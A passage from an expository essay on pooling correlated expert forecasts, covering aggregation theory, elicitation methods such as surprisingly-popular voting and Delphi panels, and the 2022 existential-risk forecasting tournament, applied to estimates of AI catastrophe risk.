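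Forecasts are hard to combine without knowing the experts' prior, even when they all share one. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, consider a reader who sees only the forecasts and wants a rule that works reasonably well in the worst case. With many equally informed and conditionally independent experts, no rule can guarantee a result much better than ignoring them and answering 50%. A reader who also knew the prior could work out the best possible answer from the forecasts. For example, a thousand forecasts of 5% could be strong evidence for catastrophe if the shared prior was below 5%, or strong evidence against it if the prior was higher.

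### Subtracting the overlap

Another approach is to work out what each person knows and count every piece of evidence only once. Clemen analysed overlapping information this way in 1987, and Babic and colleagues extend his approach. In their example, Netflix is considering a developer of television series. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, six of which succeeded. Beatrice also knows eight, but only two of hers succeeded. Each starts with a uniform prior, which works like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so Ahmed puts the chance of success at 70% and Beatrice puts it at 30%.

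An average gives 50%. When the two compare lists, they find two shows in common, both failures. Between them they know of eight successes and six failures, and adding the imaginary pair makes the chance of success 9 in 16, or 56%. The average was too low because it counted the two shared failures twice.

When nobody can check which cases the forecasters have in common, the method still gives lower and upper limits for the pooled forecast. Suppose two people each know of 100 comparable cases, five of which ended in disaster, and both forecast 5% (ignoring the prior). If they know the same five disasters but entirely different safe cases, the pooled forecast is 5 in 195, or 2.6%. If they know the same 95 safe cases but entirely different disasters, it is 10 in 105, or 9.5%.

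Which evidence people share matters, as well as how much. If members of a worried camp all discuss the same few alarming results but each privately knows of different reassuring ones, their pooled estimate should be lower than any member's estimate. If members of a sceptical camp share the reassuring results and each has noticed a different alarming one, their pooled estimate should be higher than any member's. The update formula gets both cases wrong because it applies a single correlation to all the evidence.

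The partial-information framework, which Satopää developed with co-authors, deals with forecasters whose evidence overlaps in more complicated ways. Each forecaster sees part of the information that exists about an event, and the amount that two forecasters have in common determines how closely their forecasts move together. In one version, the event happens if many small positive and negative pieces of information add up to more than zero.

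In that version, suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the information about an event with a prior of 50%, and both say 70%. The pooled forecast is 70% if they saw exactly the same information, 77% if each saw half of what the other saw, and 92% if their information did not overlap. Even a moderate overlap therefore removes most of the reason to extremize.

Sometimes a reader can't work out the right answer from the forecasts alone, even knowing exactly how the experts' evidence overlaps. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, give an example with three clues, each right three times in four, about an event with a prior of 50%. One expert sees the first and second clues, and the other sees the second and third. If the middle clue points to yes and the outer two point to no, each expert sees one clue each way and says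 50%, but somebody who saw all three would say 25%. If every clue is reversed, both experts still say 50%, but the right answer is 75%. The reader can't distinguish the two cases from the forecasts, but the experts' reasons would reveal the difference. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, develop this point into a way of paying people for explanations.

### Rules for an unknown correlation

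A reader who can't trace the overlap can use robust aggregation, which means looking for a rule that does as well as possible whatever the correlation turns out to be. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) imagine a health agency writing guidelines for a Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treating a Covid patient gains 30 points, and treating a flu patient loses 20. Studies have found coughs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and fevers in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients, but nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

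If the agency treats everyone with a cough and ignores fever, it gains 8.5 points per patient on average, whatever the correlation between the symptoms. If it instead assumes that coughs and fevers are independent within each disease, the best rule is to treat everyone except patients who have a fever and no cough, for a gain of 8.75 points. But if the assumption is wrong, that rule could gain as little as 7.5. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule using both symptoms guarantees a larger gain than using the cough alone. More generally, in any decision with two possible states of the world and two actions, using the single best source and ignoring the others gives the best protection against the worst correlation.

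Using several sources can be worthwhile when there are more actions to decide on. If the agency also has a flu treatment to allocate, it does best to allocate the Covid treatment based on coughs and the flu treatment based on fevers. By analogy, a government might rely on one group of experts for decisions about security at AI laboratories and on another for decisions about testing.

The theorem helps less with the main dispute over AI catastrophe. It assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable each source is on its own, but outsiders can't establish which camp is more reliable. It also guards against every conceivable correlation, including some that are very unlikely among real experts.

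In an extreme case from Arieli and colleagues, two people each see a different one of two coins, and an event happens if the coins show different faces. Each person says 50%, although together they know the answer. A reader who allows for every way the forecasters' information could be related therefore cannot guarantee doing better than always answering 50%.

Modest assumptions about how the experts' information is related allow a much better worst-case guarantee. Arieli and colleagues measure a rule by its regret, which is how much its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who sees all the evidence. Always answering 50% has a worst-case regret of 0.25. If the reader knows that one of two experts has seen everything the other has, but doesn't know which, a simple average has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, and the best rule has 0.0225. For two conditionally independent experts, treating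 the average of their forecasts as the prior gives a worst-case regret of 0.026.

### Learning a rule from past cases

A reader with records of past forecasts can try to learn the best pooling rule from them. Lin and Chen (2023) showed in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* that the number of past cases needed grows exponentially with the number of experts if the experts' evidence can follow any pattern of correlation. When each of n experts receives one of m possible signals, the reader needs at least about m^(n−2)/ε cases, where ε is the average squared gap the reader will accept between the learned rule and the best one.

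For ten experts with three possible signals each, and a typical gap of ten percentage points (ε = 0.01), that comes to roughly 650,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each additional expert triples the number. It is large because the reader has to learn how often each combination of signals occurs, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of experts. If the experts are conditionally independent, about 1/ε² cases (10,000 here) are enough for any number of experts.

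Lin and Chen mention four earlier studies of forecast pooling that had between 24 and 100 cases each, and there are none for AI catastrophe. Their lower bound on the number of cases needed allows any correlation between experts, but a reader who assumes some structure needs far fewer. Babichenko and Garber show that when experts see overlapping sets of conditionally independent clues, the best rule is often a weighted sum in log odds, and the number of cases needed to learn it grows only polynomially. Roughly, the rule can be learned when different combinations of clues always lead to different forecasts, which isn't true in their three-clue example. If the events being forecast change in character over time, the reader also has to know the prior.

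### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Short records also help explain why simple averages often beat estimated weights, as they did with the econometric models described earlier. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and found almost unanimous agreement that pooling improves accuracy, and that simple methods often did about as well as complex ones. Newbold and Granger (1974) also found that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and a later study using data from a competition with 1,001 economic series confirmed this. Economists call the success of simple averages the "forecast combination puzzle".

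The main explanation is the instability mentioned earlier, which can be severe. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at 0.8, equal weights are best. But in a record of 20 cases, one might by luck appear to have an error standard deviation of 0.9 and the other 1.1. The formula for optimal weights would then give the first forecaster 96% of the weight, compared with 60% if their errors were independent. In the correlated case, the pool with those weights would have a squared error about 9% larger than that of the simple average.

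*A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* proposes using one common correlation for all pairs of experts and letting the weights vary with skill. Estimating a separate correlation for each pair would require 45 numbers for ten experts. The method outperformed the alternatives on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short records. It suits the AI debate better than a full table of correlations would, but estimating skill still requires questions whose outcomes are known.

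With more data, modelling dependence can improve the combined forecast. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, used estimates from 85 people on 180 questions. In their model, people's estimates are correlated because some questions are hard for everybody. This model scored better than related models that assume independence, which were overconfident. The chance of an AI catastrophe could well be one of these hard questions, in which case even experts who have never met may make similar errors.

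### Agreement in Cooke's expert panels

The largest body of evidence on agreement among professional experts comes from panels that Roger Cooke and others have run to assess risks such as volcanic eruptions. Experts estimate several quantities, giving a median and a 90% range for each. Some of the true values are already known or will become known. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels of at least ten experts each, with a total of 698 experts and more than 10,000 forecasts.

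Agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Cooke measured agreement partly by whether experts' medians fell on the same side of the true value. Panels with more disagreement tended to have larger percentage errors but better statistical accuracy, meaning that true values fell inside the experts' ranges about as often as they should. The same was true of larger panels, though none of these relationships was strong.

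Cooke looked at where each true value fell within each expert's distribution and found a moderate correlation between experts, averaging 0.39. At that value, ten experts are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The experts' ranges were less alike than their medians, so those who missed in the same direction did not necessarily express the same uncertainty.

The method used to pool the panels' answers mattered far more than the number of experts. In an earlier study of 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues compared three methods. When they averaged the experts' medians, the average miss was 1,472 times the true value, because a few forecasts were wrong by many orders of magnitude. When they averaged the experts' whole probability distributions and took the median of the result, the average miss was 3.8 times the true value. Weighting the distributions by each expert's performance on the test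 questions reduced it to 2.2.

This is consistent with the evidence for equal weights, because Cooke's weights depend on each expert's individual performance and don't require estimating correlations, which is where the earlier methods went wrong. Cooke also developed the method himself, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. His panels estimated quantities in fields where test questions exist. A panel on AI catastrophe could answer test questions about AI progress, but nobody knows whether the experts who did well on those would also be the best judges of catastrophe.

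In Cooke's clearest result about agreement, experts whose 90% ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as everyone else's tended to be the most accurate members of accurate panels and the least accurate members of inaccurate ones. A reader would therefore have to know whether the consensus was right before using agreement to decide which experts to trust.

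## Ways of collecting opinions that reduce or reveal dependence

When a survey collects only one number from each person, readers have to guess how much evidence the respondents share. Organisers can find out more by asking respondents whose views they adopted, what they expect others to answer, and why they believe what they do. They can also collect everyone's answers before respondents see each other's.

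### Naming the people one defers to

The simplest method is for people to say how they reached their estimates and whom they defer to, as Sam Clarke urged in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. In one of his sample answers, someone thought for half an hour, put their own numbers into the Bioanchors report and got 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept the report's assumptions. In another, someone defers to Ajeya Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most.

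With these answers, a reader can count sources instead of people. If 12 of 20 respondents defer to Cotra, five defer to Daniel Kokotajlo and three report their own impressions, the 20 estimates come from at most five separate assessments.

One commenter on the post describes a case where this fails. Someone who hears technical reasons for a date from a person they respect may think the reasons persuaded them when they mostly trusted the speaker, and would then sincerely report an independent impression. Clarke replied that accepting an argument because it is convincing doesn't count as deference. But by that definition, a hundred people persuaded by the same bad argument all have independent impressions, so naming sources reveals copying but not shared arguments.

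Many people also don't answer when asked whom they defer to. Another commenter spent a year asking and rarely got a reply. In 2018 the same commenter had heard more than a dozen people predict that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. A couple of them traced the prediction through friends to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so the dozen opinions were largely one opinion. The prediction came true about a year later.

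A third commenter pointed out that people can also react against a source. If Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, says that it cannot lead to human-level AI, some of his opponents may become more confident that it will. Sceptics can react to Eliezer Yudkowsky in the same way. In both cases, people's opinions depend on someone they would not name as an influence.

### Predicting what others will say

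In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people for their own answer and for the share of others who would give each answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes, because it is large and historic. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. Since both groups expect most people to say yes, "no" gets more votes than predicted, and the rule picks it.

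*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives numbers for the Philadelphia example. In it, 60% of people vote yes and predict that 90% will vote yes, while the other 40% vote no and predict that 60% will vote yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Yes gets only 60% of the vote, less than predicted, so the rule picks no. Knowledge that everyone shares about Philadelphia raises both the actual and predicted yes votes, so comparing the two largely cancels its effect.

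Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which ideal reasoners give identical votes with identical confidence, although the right answer is yes to one and no to the other.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The art questions resemble the AI debate most closely. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and they reasonably apply this base rate to unfamiliar pieces. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because majority voting counted the shared base rate again for each voter. Forecasters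 who all start from the harmless record of past technologies could produce a similarly lopsided majority.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, by Palley and Soll, introduces pivoting, a related method for numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's estimates.

In an invented example, many people estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. They all see the same ten flips, four of them heads, and each person also sees ten private flips. The coin's true rate is 70%. People weight the two samples equally, so their estimates average 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%. To predict other people's estimates, each person averages the 40% from the shared flips with their own estimate, which is their best guess of the heads rate in the private flips they haven't seen. The predictions therefore average 47.5%, halfway between 40%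 and 55%.

The predictions are closer than the estimates to the shared flips, so the gap of 7.5 points shows which way the shared evidence has pulled the group. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" moves the average estimate away from the predictions by the size of the gap, to 62.5%. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, moves it twice as far, to 70%, which is exactly right in this case. In general, for a large group,

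best estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction) / (p × w),

where p is the share of people who have private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Organisers rarely know p or w. Rilling proves that, in his model, doubling the gap is the largest fixed correction that never has a larger expected squared error than the simple average, whatever p and w are.

The method cannot create evidence that nobody has. If people had seen only the shared flips, their estimates and predictions would both be 40%, and pivoting would leave the wrong answer unchanged. The gap between estimates and predictions is also zero when private evidence completely outweighs shared evidence, so a gap of zero could mean either situation.

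Rilling tested the methods on twelve data sets, including calorie counts, grocery prices and basketball games, and his version beat the simple average in all of them. When each informed person in a coin experiment saw different extra flips, the typical error fell from 12.8 to 9.4 percentage points. When the informed people all saw the same extra flips, it fell only from 9.3 to 8.5 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. Specialists who all know the same technical results are more like the people who saw the same flips.

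Both methods remain untested on an event such as AI catastrophe, where nobody can check the answer. There are other reasons to doubt that they would work:

- Nobody knows the equivalent of "Harrisburg". Prelec and colleagues concede that their rule can fail if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence", but that would only put the risk above or below 50%, and most of the dispute is about lower numbers.
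- Small errors matter a great deal when few people expect the event. If 8% of respondents say that catastrophe will happen and they predicted 5% on average, the rule answers yes. If they predicted 9%, it answers no. For an average estimate of 5% and an average prediction of 12%, the minimal pivot gives −2%. Palley and Soll found that pivoting helped less when a coin's true rate was close to 0 or 1.
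- Respondents may have read the published medians, or may judge other people by their own colleagues. Their predictions then measure how well they know the field's opinions, and any gap need not come from shared evidence about the risk.
- A campaigner can help an answer win by predicting low support for it. Prelec and colleagues recommend payments that reward honest predictions, which would at least make this costly.

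### A vote share reported as a probability

In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members to predict one another's answers. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the panel misdescribed these predictions as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

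Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found two mistakes in the report. It had left out the wording about the best match, although a scenario can be the closest of three without fully coming true. More seriously, the experts had predicted a share of votes, which is different from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

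Two forecasters with quite different beliefs could both have answered 23%. One thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if progress is slower (0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%). The other gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects those shares to be 80% and 4% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%).

The institute corrected both mistakes in November 2025. According to the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario. Readers therefore cannot use 23% as the probability of rapid progress when combining the panel's later estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress.

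### Asking for reasons

As the earlier example of two experts and three clues showed, experts' reasons can show shared evidence that isn't visible in their forecasts. In the model that Srinivasan and colleagues use, written explanations let a reader count each piece of evidence only once. A single explanation doesn't help, because the reader needs others to compare it with.

The model's main result is that explanations improve the pooled forecast only when the error correlation ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, because there is no overlap to remove at 0 and no expert has anything to add at 1.

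Between those extremes, the benefit of explanations depends on how the experts' evidence overlaps. By the effective-number formula, the probabilities alone of ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent opinions. If all ten share the same half of their evidence, explanations let a reader count that half once and add the ten private halves, for a total of 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5 opinions. But if each new expert has only half as much to add as the one before, the total never exceeds 2, which is also the limit without explanations. In that case, explanations only help the total approach 2 with fewer experts, so that five are worth 1.94 opinions instead of 1.67.

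A group can therefore have a low effective number because it knows little or because it has published only its conclusions.

In Srinivasan and colleagues' model, experts have no natural incentive to put effort into writing explanations, because the person collecting the forecasts would adopt their numbers anyway. They propose that the collector ignore any forecast without an explanation and reward experts more the more they improve the collected forecast. Scoring the improvement requires a known outcome, so for questions without one they sketch a variant that stops at a random point and scores everyone against the collector's final belief. In a real camp, this variant could reward an expert for repeating a bad argument that later members also accept, though the conditions for honesty may hold in theory.

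They leave experiments to future work, and real explanations will be messier than the model's, because people come up with some of their reasons after making a forecast. But the method could be tried on the 1.7 million words of explanations that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected in its first three waves. A researcher could count how many forecasters rely on the same few arguments.

### Private answers before discussion

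*Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) summarizes the usual advice to managers, which is to have contributors write down independent estimates before a discussion in which everyone can take part equally. The 2022 forecasting tournament likewise collected private forecasts before participants tried to persuade one another. Experiments have had mixed results on whether the discussion helps.

Lorenz and co-authors (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 people answer each factual question five times. Some of them saw other people's answers between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, members of a group that starts out biased move towards the most common answers and end up agreeing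 on a value that can be far from the truth.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) compared networks in which everyone had the same number of contacts with networks in which a few central people had many. According to *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, social influence made both individual estimates and the group average more accurate in the equal networks. In the centralised networks, the group's error was more likely to grow.

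Equal influence can't explain the improvement, because if everyone moves halfway towards the group's average, the average doesn't change. It improves only if the people who are further from the truth move further. Suppose the right answer is 50 and two people say 50 and 60. If the first doesn't move and the second moves halfway to their average of 55, the new average is 53.75. This works when people who know more revise their answers less, but on AI catastrophe some of the people who revise least may be stubborn rather than well informed.

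Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain the conflicting results. They found that the effect of network structure depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. For example, if five people guess 10, 10, 12, 15 and 153 and the truth is 12, the average is 40. A group that followed one dominant member, picked at random, would be closer to the truth four times in five. If the guesses were 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, the average would be exactly right, and following a dominant member could not improve on it. Nobody knows which pattern estimates of AI catastrophe risk resemble, because the true risk is unknown.

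Joaquin Navajas and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017). They asked a live audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, allowing 20 seconds for each. People answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, and finally revised their own answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

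Stafford points out in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that much of the data was incomplete, and that the final analysis used 280 groups, or 1,400 people. He also shows that the accuracy of the private answers varied by question. The average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres, close to the true 324, but the average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when the right answer was 134. Stafford suspects that people counted the emperors they could remember, an error that averaging cannot remove. Discussion can help if someone in the group knows better and the others can recognise it.

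Navajas's groups also talked separately, so a mistake in one could not spread to another. A field whose members all read the same forums lacks that protection. Organisers could partly restore it by having several small groups of AI experts discuss the evidence separately and pooling one answer from each, though the experts would still be influenced by what they had all read.

### A Delphi study of AI risk

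In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity of only the risks in their own areas, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

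Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the numerical answers, each other's anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers.

On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals, the figure was about 17%, or 9% with cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" here includes a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, both far less severe than extinction.

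Saeri and colleagues measured consensus only for ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it (more than 50% in the supplement). When the median for a group's vulnerability was 5, experts reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was 3. Part of that contrast may come from the definition, because a median of 5 means at least half the answers are already 5, which makes the second condition easy to meet.

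The study did not apply such a test to the probabilities of catastrophe, on which the experts still differed sharply. It reports agreement at the end but not how much closer the answers moved from round to round, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement came from the feedback.

Even a large movement would not show that the answers had become more accurate. Suppose ten experts have independent, equally large errors, and each moves halfway towards the average after seeing it. The spread of their answers halves, but the average stays the same and so is no more accurate. Each expert is individually more accurate because each answer now draws on the other nine, but their errors now correlate at 0.23. Together, the ten revised opinions are only as informative as 3.3 independent opinions of the same individual accuracy. An outsider who took the narrower spread as a sign of greater certainty,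 or treated the revised answers as ten separate assessments, would be overconfident.

The feedback can also add a shared influence, because everybody who rated a risk could read the same AI-written summary. If the summary overstated one side, it could push many answers in the same direction. Agreement would also have risen if dissenters were overrepresented among the 58 people who dropped out. The pre-filled answers probably reduced convergence, because leaving a number alone takes less effort than changing it.

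Some convergence is useful even without new evidence. One expert noticed that the question about AI performing unequally across groups didn't say whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. When experts settle such ambiguities, they stop disagreeing about wording and readers can compare their estimates.

After the five-year period ends in 2030, researchers will be able to check for some of the risks whether the final answers were more accurate than the first ones. Until then, the first-round answers are the better guide to how independent the experts were, because the experts gave them before seeing one another's answers.

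## What forecasting records say about whom to weight

In principle, researchers could use a record of past forecasts to estimate how strongly experts' errors correlate, instead of guessing. They would compare the squared error of a large group's average forecast with that of a typical member. If the average had 60% of the typical member's squared error, the correlation ρ would be about 0.6, including the effect of any bias the whole group shared. Researchers could also use the record to check whether worried or sceptical forecasters deserve more weight. Some people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe now have such a record, but it is short and mostly concerns other questions.

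### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which participants explained their forecasts and tried to improve one another's. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

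The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so they instead gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what the other participants would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

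Superforecasters' advantage at this task is weaker evidence for low estimates than it seems, because it came from predicting one another. They were no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so the bonus may partly have rewarded them for knowing their own group.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table takes the medians for all causes from the announcement and the AI medians from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

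| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The AI experts' estimated odds of extinction were about eight times the superforecasters'. Some of that difference could come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

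People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So part of a person's AI estimate seems to reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is. Two people could share that view without having read any of the same work on AI, and a reader who compared only their sources would miss the dependence between their estimates.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views once there is little risk of embarrassing feedback. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but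 not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run.

The pattern also has a more charitable explanation, since someone who expects ordinary progress for a few years and disaster several decades later would make exactly these forecasts. Whatever the reason, the failure to converge helps an outsider in one way. The discussion barely moved the two groups' estimates, so it can't have made them much more dependent on each other.

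### How accurate the short-range forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute published its analysis in September 2025 and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is the gap between the 50th and the 57th percentile. The overall record therefore gives an outsider no good reason to weight either superforecasters or experts more heavily.

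Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing a group did. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. So the participants' errors partly cancelled, and ρ on these questions must have been well below 1. We can't estimate ρ more exactly from the summary, because it gives the gain relative to how much participants differed in skill, and calculating ρ requires the size of their errors.

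Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. There is weak evidence that the pooled forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The test still distinguished participants from the public, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

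The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible. Even with complete records for all 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would not have been significant, and luck strongly affects scores from 38 questions.

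A longer record of the same kind might not help much either, because the participants most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators. Where their forecasts nearly match, the outcome can't show which group forecasts better.

### Errors that both groups made

The AI benchmarks produced the largest surprises. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

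| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Good forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to things that happen, so no single row proves a mistake. But AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions. The median expert had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster had expected it in 2035.

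Both groups were also wrong in the same direction about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

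So forecasters shared errors across the two groups as well as within them. Averaging the two groups' figures for the AI outcomes gives 17%, which is less accurate than the experts' figure alone. Extremizing that average away from 50% would have made it even less accurate. An outsider who treated the groups as independent sources would have been too confident that AI progress would be slow.

The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This helps explain why the two groups had almost the same overall score despite their different expectations.

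An outsider who cares only about AI could reasonably look at the AI questions alone, where the experts clearly did better. The four results are dependent because they share one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Multiplying the four ratios in the table, which treats the results as independent, gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. The ratio is about 5 if the correlation between the results is 0.5, and about 2.8 if the four together carry only as much evidence as one. Even a ratio of 2.8 is a reason to trust these experts somewhat more about the speed of AI progress.

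How much this should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on how the risk varies with speed. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and domain experts' from 2% to 6%, although only about 20 experts answered. A superforecaster persuaded that AGI would arrive by then would have roughly quadrupled their estimate. If both groups had been persuaded, the gap between them would have shrunk only from about ninefold to sixfold in odds, so most of their disagreement must be about something other than whether AGI arrives by 2070.

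The shared error shows that superforecasters and experts can make the same mistake about AI, so a reader who pools their forecasts should allow for some correlation between the groups. It doesn't show that both groups underestimate catastrophe, because they could have underestimated the pace of AI progress while being too pessimistic about people's ability to control the result.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

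Some critics of the tournament thought its participants had not discussed AI enough to understand one another. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023, in the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of these were superforecasters. They also recruited 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find this second group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

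Participants read background material, debated on a private forum and held regular video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement well.

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited growing government and public attention to AI that spring, and only one cited a better understanding of a historical base rate, how often other species died out after humans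 arose. Most of the small convergence may therefore have had little to do with the debate.

How tightly each group clustered depends on the scale. In percentage points, the 11 sceptics look almost unanimous, with first estimates between 0.0000001% and 3%, while the concerned group ranged from 4% to 65%. In odds, the highest sceptic estimate was about 30 million times the lowest, compared with a factor of 45 in the concerned group, so the sceptics do not form a tight cluster on a log-odds scale.

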